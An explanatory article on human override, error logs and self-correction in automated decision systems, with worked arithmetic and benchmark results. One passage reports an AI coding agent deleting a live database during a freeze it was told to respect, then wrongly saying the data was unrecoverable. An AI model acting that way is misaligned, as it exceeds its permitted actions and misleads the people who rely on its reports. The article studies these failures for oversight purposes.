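# Human override and self-correction in automated decision systems

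## The two safeguards and the claim made for them

An automated decision system is software that decides a case, or recommends a decision that a person usually adopts. Public agencies use these systems for benefit claims, banks for loan applications, hospitals for medical alerts and insurers for treatment authorisations. Software agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, make such a decision each time they choose their next action. The software may use machine learning or fixed rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats both as automated decision-making.

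Recommendations belong in the definition because people may follow them even when they have the final say. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, adopted a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation".

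Organisations often want to use such a system before they have fully tested it, and they tend to offer two reassurances. The first is that a person can override the system, which means stopping, replacing or changing a decision before it takes effect. The second is that the system corrects itself. It keeps an error log, which records its decisions, the failures it detected and the response to each, and it repairs what it finds. The organisations argue that although the system will make mistakes, people and software will together catch the ones that matter, and the system will improve with use.

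A system is "not fully tested" if nobody has enough evidence from its intended use to support the reliability its makers or users claim for it. This can be true of a changed version of a well-tested system as well as of new software.

Part of the argument is sound, because some learning has to happen in use. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, an article about software that manages itself, thought it "virtually impossible" to build test systems as large and complex as real ones. But they suggested running a new component alongside an established one that does a similar job. This gives the operator a second answer to check against, which an override button and an error log do not.

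It is doubtful that human overseers will catch every error. The EDPS calls it a flawed assumption that operators will detect and deal with every anomaly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report a harsher criticism, that oversight may mainly serve to legitimise imperfect systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They also warn that bad design can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the means to do so.

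Suppose an agency uses an automated system to decide 10,000 benefit claims a month, and 1,000 of the decisions are wrong, either refusing people who qualify or paying people who don't. Both figures are hypothetical and chosen for easy arithmetic. A decision is "wrong" if it differs from the ground truth, which is the correct decision as someone would establish it independently of the system.

The argument succeeds only if the software or a caseworker corrects most of those 1,000 bad decisions before they do harm. But nobody at the agency knows which of the 10,000 decisions are bad, and the 9,000 right ones pass through the same two safeguards. If corrections and overrides together made only 2 per cent of the right decisions wrong, the agency would have 180 new errors to weigh against those it had fixed.

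### Forms of human authority

"A person can override it" may describe quite different arrangements, and most of the difference lies in timing.

Under approval before action, the system proposes an action and a person must agree before it happens. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. Under supervision with power to stop, the system acts by itself while a person watches. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "human-on-the-loop" system. The two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a caseworker must approve a refusal, the claim waits while she is at lunch, but if she only supervises, the refusal letter goes out and the record looks the same as if she had read the case and found nothing wrong.

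Reversal means undoing a decision after it has taken effect, for instance on appeal. It is a weaker protection for the claimant, who may have gone weeks without money by then, and it usually depends on someone complaining. The EDPS therefore concentrates on real-time oversight, which lets an operator step in before the output takes effect.

Sterz and colleagues count all of these as human oversight, along with adjusting the system's parameters to get better results. Adjusting parameters affects far more than a single case. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-generated report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer who watches performance drift over many cases and eventually retrains the system. An agency could grant much of one power and little of the other. For example, a caseworker might be able to overturn the same kind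 of refusal forty times a month but have no authority to change the rule that produces it.

### Forms of self-correction

Self-correction is a system's detection and repair of its own errors, and it also has a narrow and a wide form. In the narrow form, the system revises a decision. It might draft a refusal, run a check, find that it misread a payslip and approve the claim. In the wide form, the system changes itself, so that it reads later payslips differently. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of correction methods for the models behind chatbots, makes a similar distinction between correction during training, which alters the model, and correction during or after generation, which alters only a particular output.

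The distinction matters for testing because a bad revision harms one claimant, while a bad change to the system can affect all 10,000 claims next month. It also weakens the agency's evidence about the system, which came from the earlier version. Each time the system changes itself, the new version is untested until someone checks it.

Systems also differ in the information they use to correct themselves. Self-correction is intrinsic when it uses no information from outside the system, as when a language model rereads its own answer and comments on it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), another survey, contrasts this with correction that uses external information: a program that runs the model's code, a search engine, human feedback, or the right answer itself. Errors that remain after self-correction are called residual errors, and the people with override powers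 have to find them.

### The monitor, analyse, plan and execute cycle

The standard engineering model of self-correction comes from Kephart and Chess. Their employer, IBM, had warned in 2001 that computer installations were growing too complex for people to run. It proposed a remedy it called "autonomic" computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious thought.

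Kephart and Chess divide such a system into a managed element, which does the ordinary work, and an autonomic manager, which oversees it. The manager first monitors the element by collecting measurements through sensors. *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) mentions response times and memory use as examples for a web server. The manager then analyses the measurements to see whether something is wrong and why, plans a change, and executes it through effectors, the controls that act on the managed element. It then monitors the result and repeats the cycle. All four steps share a store of knowledge, which holds the historical logs and the policies (*Embedded System Evolution in IoT System Development Based on MAPE-K Loop Mechanism*, 2022). The initials of the four steps and of "knowledge" give the model its usual name, MAPE-K. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*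 (2025), a review of research, still sorts the literature by this model.

Kephart and Chess describe an imagined upgrade that installs five new modules in an accounting system. Minutes later, automatic regression tests, which check that a change has not broken what worked before, find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately reverts to its old version. A diagnostic component then analyzes the log files and the dependencies between modules, and infers which of the three caused the faulty output. It sends a ticket to a software developer, who debugs the module for a later upgrade.

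The tests can detect the fault because there is an earlier result to compare with. In the article's drawing, an amount that was $1,102.98 under the old version appears as $102.98 under the new one. A benefits system deciding a fresh claim has no such earlier result, and a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal. The software withdraws the bad version and narrows down the cause, but a developer makes the final repair.

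People can in fact enter the cycle at every step, although its inventors hoped to need fewer of them. Cleland-Huang and colleagues, who work on rescue drones, go through the steps one by one and add a human part to each. Applied to the imagined benefits agency, the result might look like this:

| Step | What the software does | Where a person can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Records decisions, complaints and successful appeals | A caseworker flags a decision that looks wrong |
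| Analyse | Finds that refusals cluster among people with irregular incomes | An analyst checks whether this is a fault, and what causes it |
| Plan | Drafts a new rule for reading income records | A manager approves, amends or rejects the rule |
| Execute | Applies the rule to new claims | Staff halt the change, restore the old version or decide claims by hand |
| Knowledge | Stores the logs, rules and goals | Officials set the goals and correct the records |

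The table does not include ordinary overrides, where a caseworker changes one refusal into an approval. An override of this kind acts on the output of the managed element and may never reach the manager. Unless the monitoring step detects it, the claimant gets her money but the system keeps making the same mistake.

The early literature describes several ways repair can go wrong. Huebscher and McCann caution that healing must not do further harm, for example by introducing new bugs. A plan can also arrive after the condition that prompted it has passed. Two rules may require incompatible actions. Sometimes this conflict appears only when the system is running, and a human may then have to settle it. Kephart and Chess add that people still have to set the goals, and that an autonomic system greatly magnifies the consequences of setting them badly. If the agency's officials specify "fewer overpayments"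 and forget wrongful refusals, the cycle can run exactly as designed and still make matters worse.

Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, applied the cycle to NVIDIA's internal chatbot, which serves more than 30,000 employees. Over three months they collected 495 answers that users had marked with a thumbs-down, and traced 26 of them to routing errors. For instance, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the part of the system that handles public holidays. Extrapolating from about half the sample, they estimated that bad rephrasing of the question caused another 3.2 per cent or so. They then fine-tuned models on examples of each fault, and the new router reached 96 per cent accuracy.

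Shukla and colleagues speak of "self-improving systems", which seems generous. Users supplied the complaints, and the diagnosis relied partly on manual analysis. The two faults they repaired account for fewer than one in ten of the complaints. This is a sensible way to maintain software, but self-correction can still depend on many people.

Kephart and Chess expected automation to begin by collecting information for human administrators, then to give advice, and to take over lower-level decisions as people's faith in it grew. The argument for deploying an untested system reverses this order. The software gets its authority at the start, and people are supposed to come to trust it later, based on the log.

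### When oversight is effective

Having a person somewhere in the system does little to establish that oversight is effective. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much she needs depends on the setting. A factory robot might need a stop button, whereas for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough for her to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. A "pseudo-option" doesn't count, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a procedure in which nobody considers her objections. The EDPS describes a similar case in England in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades and about 40 per cent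 of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

She needs epistemic access, meaning she must know enough about the situation to recognize that a risk exists and what she could do about it. Her knowledge can have gaps, but a caseworker who sees the word "refuse" and a name, without the income records behind the decision, could hardly tell one of the 1,000 wrong decisions from one of the 9,000 right ones.

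Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Sleep deprivation or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning that she must want to reduce the risk. She may lack them out of malice, but more ordinary reasons are probably more common. A recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfairness may find that the two duties conflict. Paperwork meant to strengthen oversight could also weaken it. An overseer who has to file a report after each override may let a bad decision stand because she doubts she could justify changing it.

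Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. So on their account, an agency can't fairly blame its caseworkers for a wrong decision if it gave them no real power over the decision or didn't let them see the evidence.

The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions describe the overseer's position and capacities, which an agency could assess before the system decides any claims. Gaube and colleagues instead define effectiveness by results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, and the argument for deployment depends on such results. The four conditions are still useful because an override power that plainly fails one of them should not count as a safeguard.

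Two habits of judgement can mislead even a well-placed overseer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, uses a formal definition from earlier research that also includes missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. Automation bias would leave the agency's 1,000 wrong decisions in place, while algorithm aversion could lead the overseer to overturn some of its 9,000 right ones.

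Not everyone is averse to algorithms. *Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment in which 66 per cent of participants chose to delegate a decision to an algorithm rather than to another person, although they knew the two were equally accurate. When participants could adjust the recommendation, the share choosing the algorithm rose by 7 percentage points. Offering an override can therefore make people more willing to accept a system, whether or not their overrides are any good.

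## What an error log records and what it misses

The imagined benefits agency can cheaply store a row for each of its 10,000 monthly decisions. The contents of those rows determine whether they help anyone find mistakes.

If the system refuses a claim because it misread a payslip, an analyst looking for the fault needs the scanned payslip that the system received, not just the income figure it extracted. She needs to know which version of the software was running, since the current version may read the same payslip correctly. She also needs the output, with any score or reason attached. If a caseworker reviewed the refusal, she needs to know what was on the caseworker's screen, so that she can tell an error of judgement from a lack of evidence. The log should also show whether the refusal went out, whether someone overrode it, and whether an appeal later reversed it. Finally, she needs the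 ground truth and a note of how someone established it.

A computer can store nearly all of this when the decision is made or soon after. The ground truth usually arrives later, if at all, and from another source. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, want assessors to set a rule in advance for determining the right answer and to apply it independently of the system's own score. They concede that logging everything may not be feasible, but point to an American field trial of vehicle safety alerts that came close. The trial recorded video, along with sensor data ten times a second. Analysts reviewed the recordings afterwards, and the trial's classification covered missed alerts as well as false ones.

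Until someone supplies the ground truth, a log entry shows what was decided but not whether it was wrong. An error is logged as an error only if an automatic check, a complaint, an override or an appeal reveals it. Employees flagged wrong answers from NVIDIA's chatbot by clicking a thumbs-down button, so an employee who believed a wrong answer had no reason to flag it.

The number of errors in a log depends on how many errors the system makes and how good people and software are at detecting them. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, gets 1,000 wrong, and detects 150 of those errors. Its log shows an error rate of 1.5 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. If the agency cut its appeals staff and detected only 75, the logged rate would halve, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the system's accuracy.

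### Errors that nobody notices

Some faults damage the log along with the decisions. *The Reversal Gap*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), describes a case from the November 2008 election in Humboldt County, California. The county's software counted 197 mail ballots from one precinct and later deleted them, leaving no trace of them in its audit log. The manufacturer confirmed the deletion after examining the database and, according to Zinner, had known about the flaw since 2004.

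Volunteers discovered the loss by running all of the roughly 60,000 paper ballots through an ordinary scanner and counting them with separate software. California's mandatory audit would have missed it, because the audit hand-counted only ballots cast at polling places, in 1 per cent of precincts, and the lost ballots had come by post.

The volunteers succeeded because their evidence didn't pass through the faulty software. A benefits agency could do something similar by having caseworkers decide a random sample of claims again, using the original documents and without seeing the system's answers. If they redid 200 claims and disagreed with the system on 20, the agency could estimate an error rate of roughly 7 to 15 per cent, assuming the caseworkers were right. The estimate would include errors that nobody had complained about. But the sample has to cover every kind of claim, or it will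 have the same weakness as California's audit.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Deciding a claim a second time works as a check when the documents already contain the right answer. A loan decision is harder to check because the right answer depends on what the borrower does later. The bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it lends to her. If it rejects someone who would have repaid, nothing happens later that could reveal the mistake.

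The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines whether its outcome, called a "label" in machine learning, is recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released him. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all cases.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and lends to 600 people, 30 of whom default. Its log shows a default rate of 5 per cent. If it had lent to everyone, the number of defaults could have been anything from 30 to 430, a rate between 3 and 43 per cent. Nothing in the log narrows that range. The bank also can't tell how many of its 400 refusals were mistakes, which could be any number from none to all 400.

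To do better, an analyst has to assume something about the people the bank refused. Analysts commonly assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded details. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates from an assumption of this kind and the requirement that every type of applicant has some chance of being selected. If the decision-maker may have used information missing from the record, the paper derives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain measures of loss.

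Records can omit information that influenced a decision. A loan officer may notice something in an interview and never write it down. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that applicants' decisions to accept a loan on the offered terms probably depend on private information. Bail also involves decisions by two people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a judge first sets an amount and the defendant then pays it or doesn't, so a missing outcome can reflect either person's decision.

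Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a way round this that they call contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose one loan officer approves 90 per cent of applicants and a stricter colleague approves 80 per cent. The analyst takes the lenient officer's approved loans, whose outcomes are known, and has the algorithm reject the riskiest until its approval rate also falls to 80 per cent. She then compares defaults among the remaining loans with defaults among the strict officer's. The comparison is fair if both officers received a similar mix of applicants. However, it can't show whether the people whom even the most lenient officer turned down would have repaid. To find that out, the bank would have to approve some of them at random and accept the losses.

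D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the problem to judging a new system with data from the decisions it is meant to improve. The same problem can arise when a system corrects itself. The benefits agency can audit the people it pays and find those who didn't qualify, but people it wrongly refused will probably appear in the log only if they appeal. The log therefore contains mostly overpayments. Software that adjusted itself to reduce the logged errors would tend to refuse more people, which would improve its record.

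### Outcomes that an intervention removes

An override or automatic safeguard can also remove the evidence of whether it was needed. If a nurse responds to an alert by giving antibiotics and the patient recovers, the recovery is equally consistent with a true alarm and a false one. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that the car had to brake.

Their example is a safety monitor, a piece of software that examines each manoeuvre that the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. Here are four consecutive entries from a log they made up to illustrate the method:

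| Entry | Speed (m/s) | Distance to object (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Monitor's decision | Right decision | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 14.9 | 23.1 | 7.5 | Intervene | Intervene | Reconstructed | Correct |
| 420 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 7.3 | Intervene | Allow | Reconstructed | False positive |
| 421 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 7.1 | Allow | Allow | Observed | Correct |
| 422 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | Allow | Intervene | Observed | False negative |

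If the monitor allowed a manoeuvre and nothing else interfered, an assessor can look at what happened next. If it intervened, she has to use the data from just before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. This can be fairly easy in a simulation. Terrosi and colleagues, whom Salako and Muhammad cite, record runs of a simulated controller and then replay them with the monitor switched on. It is harder on real roads because other people react. Schwall and colleagues, who worked with data from public roads, had to model how other road users might have behaved as well as where the car would have gone.

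Every "reconstructed" label depends on a model that could be wrong, and Salako and Muhammad say that their analysis leaves out this uncertainty. The log should at least mark which labels are observed and which are reconstructed. Otherwise a reader may mistake the assessor's simulation for something that happened on the road.

When a caseworker overrides the system by changing a refusal to an approval, the log shows that she disagreed with it but not whether she was right. An agency that counted every override as a system error would be assuming that caseworkers are always right to override.

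### Why the type of failure matters

Salako and Muhammad next imagine a log of 50,000 decisions the monitor made under one set of driving conditions. Once the ground truth is known, the log contains two false positives, where the monitor intervened needlessly, two false negatives, where it should have intervened and didn't, and 49,996 correct decisions. A cruder log would record only the total of four failures.

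An assessor may want to know the type of each error because a needless stop and a missed collision do different amounts of harm. Salako and Muhammad show that a log without types can also mislead an assessor who cares only about the overall failure rate, even if she uses it cautiously.

The cautious method they examine is conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities on the evidence. In the conservative version, she states only what she can justify, for instance that she is 90 per cent confident the monitor meets its design target. Many different sets of starting beliefs fit that statement. The method finds the one that would leave her least confident in the monitor after seeing the log, and she reports that lowest confidence, which seems as if it can't be too optimistic.

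To see how it can be, write *p* for the probability of a false positive on any one decision and *q* for the probability of a false negative, so that the overall failure probability is *p* + *q*. Suppose the log shows one failure in *n* decisions. If the type is unknown, the probability of such a record is proportional to

(*p* + *q*)(1 − *p* − *q*)^(*n* − 1).

If the assessor knows that the failure was a false positive, it is proportional to

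*p*(1 − *p* − *q*)^(*n* − 1).

One of her possible starting beliefs is that a good monitor never intervenes needlessly, so *p* is zero and any failures are false negatives. The first expression is then still above zero, which means a good monitor could have produced the record, but the second is exactly zero, which means it could not have. The lowest confidence she can report therefore falls to zero, and no amount of later correct operation can raise it. An assessor with the cruder log gets a figure above zero from the same events and believes she has been careful.

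The result of zero comes from a peculiar belief, and Salako and Muhammad show what happens when the assessor has evidence against it. If she can justify giving each type of failure at least some tiny probability, her confidence can recover, though it may take a very long time. In one of their scenarios, the monitor needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions after a single failure, roughly a thousand times as many as the analysis without types would require. The scenario is illustrative, and the mathematics treats each decision as an independent draw under stable conditions, which real driving only approximates. If the log contains no failures, leaving out their types makes no difference.

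Someone who has only the total number of failures can calculate the confidence for every possible number of false positives (zero, one or two if there were two failures) and report the lowest result. The only drawback is that the reported figure looks worse. For the benefits agency, it is simpler to record whether each error was an overpayment or a wrongful refusal.

### The Post Office Horizon case

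Incomplete records do more damage when an institution treats them as the truth. The British Post Office used accounting software called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch contractually liable for the loss.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) found that in each such case the Post Office asserted that the loss was real and Horizon's data "wholly reliable". Many of the losses were illusory. As a result, the inquiry concluded, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and many thousands more were wrongly held responsible for money that had never gone missing. The BBC's *All Post Office Horizon victims entitled to free legal advice* reports more than 900 prosecutions. According to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, from the Department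 for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people by the end of September 2026.

People decided whom to prosecute, but they adopted Horizon's figures much as a caseworker might adopt a recommendation. Missing money and software error were both possible explanations for a recorded shortfall, and telling them apart required evidence from outside Horizon. The Post Office treated Horizon's figure as the truth, which turned a possible software error into an accusation against a person. Subpostmasters' protests could have helped detect errors, as the thumbs-down button does, if the Post Office had been willing to count them as evidence.

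*Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a 2025 UK government call for evidence, describes how the law on computer evidence changed in England and Wales. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the other side shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it worked.

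Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* notes that, in principle, little is needed to raise such a doubt. The person accused may still be unable to do so in practice. Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords how someone could challenge a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The accused subpostmaster needed the error log, but the Post Office was on the other side of the case. It took a December 2019 judgment in group litigation, *Bates v The Post Office Ltd*, to expose the weakness of the presumption.

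The government's call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that the presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when peers debated an amendment to replace it. The speakers expected the government to offer changes to court procedure instead, and one complained that this would leave the "absurdity" in place. Lord Beamish thought ministers had treated the subject as "too hard to deal with".

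He also described the first appeal to reach court over Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks. When he first raised the matter, the Post Office had no information about Capture, so people accused on the basis of its output had no log to examine. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how the program had worked.

### How accurately AI systems report their own failures

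A software agent's log may include a plain-English account of what the system did and how it went, which Horizon never produced. This account needs checking like any other output of the system, though readers may be tempted to treat it as testimony.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. By his own account, posted as it happened, the agent deleted his live database during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. When he questioned it, the agent replied that it had deleted the data and that a rollback could not restore it. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Someone who trusted the whole reply might have given up on recoverable data.

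Systems also report their confidence in each decision, and a log may store it. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested whether reported confidence tracks accuracy. She gave six language models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. With no hint about where the answers came from, DeepSeek V4 was right 23 per cent of the time, below the one in three expected from guessing, and reported an average confidence of 88 per cent. Claude Fable 5 was right 94 per cent of the time and reported an average confidence of 67 per cent.

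For five of the six models, confidence was either uncorrelated with correctness or higher when the model was wrong. On this task, it was easier to tell from a confidence figure which model had produced it than whether the answer was correct. Lee also revealed the true ages and asked the models to explain their choices. The model with the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence referred to stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. A convincing diagnosis in a log is therefore weak evidence that the system's judgement is good.

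Lee calls this a case study because it uses three texts on one topic, and she identified the references to stereotyping by searching for the word. She cites work by Kaddour and colleagues (2026) that extends the finding of overconfidence to agents working on multi-step tasks. The AI tools she used to run her study also made several confident errors, which people caught before publication.

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method intended to train models to report their failures more honestly. After answering, the model writes a separate "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault does not lower the answer's score. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

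That is encouraging, although it is a developer's measurement of its own model. It also concerns failures that the model could in principle recognise, such as ignoring an instruction. A benefits system that misreads a payslip with no sign of a problem would not report the error. For an agent, a log made by other software of the commands it ran and what each one returned is more dependable than its own account. Lemkin's rollback was a check of this kind, since its result did not depend on the agent's description.

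## How systems detect and correct their own errors

To correct an error, a system has to detect that something is wrong, localise the fault (find where it arose) and repair it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes this process in a software agent using an airline's website. The agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at the next step, but needed three more steps to reopen the airline's page and resume its search. Leaving the airline's page gives a visible sign of error, but misreading a payslip may not.

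The share of errors that a system fixes depends on both detection and repair. If it detects 75 per cent of its wrong decisions and repairs 80 per cent of those, it fixes 60 per cent overall. It can also introduce an error if it flags a correct decision as wrong and changes it.

### The arithmetic of correction

Write *a* for the system's accuracy before correction, *c* for the share of wrong decisions that it fixes, and *b* for the share of right decisions that it breaks. Accuracy after correction is then

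*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The benefits agency's system makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 90 per cent of them right. If it can fix 60 per cent of its errors and wrongly changes 0.5 per cent of its right decisions, it corrects 600 of the 1,000 wrong decisions and creates 45 new errors among the 9,000 right ones. That leaves 445 errors and raises accuracy to 95.55 per cent.

The agency's log would list 645 changed decisions. A claim is either approved or refused, so every change either fixed an error or created one, but the agency can't tell which from the log without the ground truth. If it called all 645 changes "corrections", it would be wrong about 7 per cent of them.

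Correction reduces errors only if it fixes more decisions than it breaks, which means that *b* has to be below *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. For this agency the limit is 600 in 9,000, or 6.7 per cent. The limit falls quickly as the system gets better, as the table shows for the same *c* and *b*:

| Accuracy before | Errors before | Fixed | Created | Errors after | Highest *b* at which correction helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
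| 90% | 1,000 | 600 | 45 | 445 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 500 | 300 | 48 | 248 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 90 | 0.6% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 0.3% |

In the last row, the same correction step that more than halved the agency's errors increases the number of errors. Reitich (2026) applies this accounting to language models in *Correction and Corruption* and points out that a model with 95 per cent accuracy gets worse if it breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers, even if it fixes every wrong one. Liu and Meng derive the same threshold in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* and propose it as a rule for when a model should stop revising.

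The formula counts every error alike. An agency that thought a wrongful refusal worse than an overpayment would have to calculate the two separately.

### What happens when language models revise their answers

Most measurements of self-correction come from language models, because researchers can give a model thousands of questions with known answers and ask it to reconsider its responses. The early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent, perhaps because the wrong options are often plausible enough that a model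 asked to reconsider switches to one of them.

Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When they did this themselves, GPT-4's score on the arithmetic rose to 97.5 per cent. But this method set *b* to zero, because the model never revised a right answer and so couldn't break one. The benefits agency can't use this method because it has no list of right answers.

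Comparing a model's total right answers before and after self-correction doesn't show how many mistakes it fixed or how many right answers it changed to wrong ones. In Huang and colleagues' sample of 200 arithmetic problems, GPT-4's total fell from 191 to 183. Reitich shows that it could have spoiled eight right answers and fixed no mistakes, or spoiled 17 and fixed all nine mistakes. When it had the right answers to guide it, it must have fixed exactly four of the nine.

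Later studies found greater but uneven improvement. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, CorrectBench, to compare correction methods on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They took about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy from 86.5 to 91.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 18.6 to 40.7 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

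The second gain warrants some caution. GPQA questions normally have four options, so blind guessing should score 25 per cent, and a starting score below that suggests something besides reasoning was going wrong. Huang and colleagues had already found that a poor first prompt can make self-correction look more effective than it is. On one writing task, a fuller first prompt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. DeepSeek-V3, which already had some self-checking built into its training, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most of CorrectBench.

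Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted fixed and broken answers separately. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, which covered 29 models whose weights are public. Two of the combinations show how much the starting point matters:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17% | 89% |
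| Wrong answers fixed (*c*) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers broken (*b*) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but revision still lowered its accuracy because it started with so many more right answers. When Zhang tried five different instructions on the reading questions, the more forceful ones increased the number of right answers broken more than the number of wrong answers fixed. The 82 results come from runs with different procedures, so small differences between models mean little.

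Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, suspected that whether self-correction helps depends on the task. They tested five models: Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Gemini Pro model whose version varied by task. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Every model improved on this task, with Mistral Large rising from 35 to 65 per cent. On reasoning and knowledge questions, the gains were smaller and the models changed more right answers to wrong ones. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns and ended up with a worse score.

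Their figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a fairly recent model, are enough to work out *b* and *c*. On open-ended questions from a hard reasoning test, the model fixed 9.4 per cent of its wrong answers and broke 0.5 per cent of its right ones. On the multiple-choice part of the same test, it fixed 25 per cent and broke 3.5 per cent. Its accuracy rose slightly on both parts, from 81 and 84 per cent respectively.

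A benefits system with the first pair of rates would fix 94 errors a month and create 45, leaving 951 rather than 445. With the second pair, it would fix 250 and create about 315, so the agency would be better off without self-correction. A reasoning test can't be expected to predict performance on benefit claims, but the assumed figure of 60 per cent looks high for a system that corrects itself without outside information.

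### Why errors survive

A model may fail to fix an answer because it doesn't notice the mistake or because it can't find anything better. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured these abilities separately, using 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and three older models:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Fixed when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) |
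| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many mistakes as it detected. This is possible because a model can work through a problem again and reach the right answer without detecting what was wrong with its earlier one.

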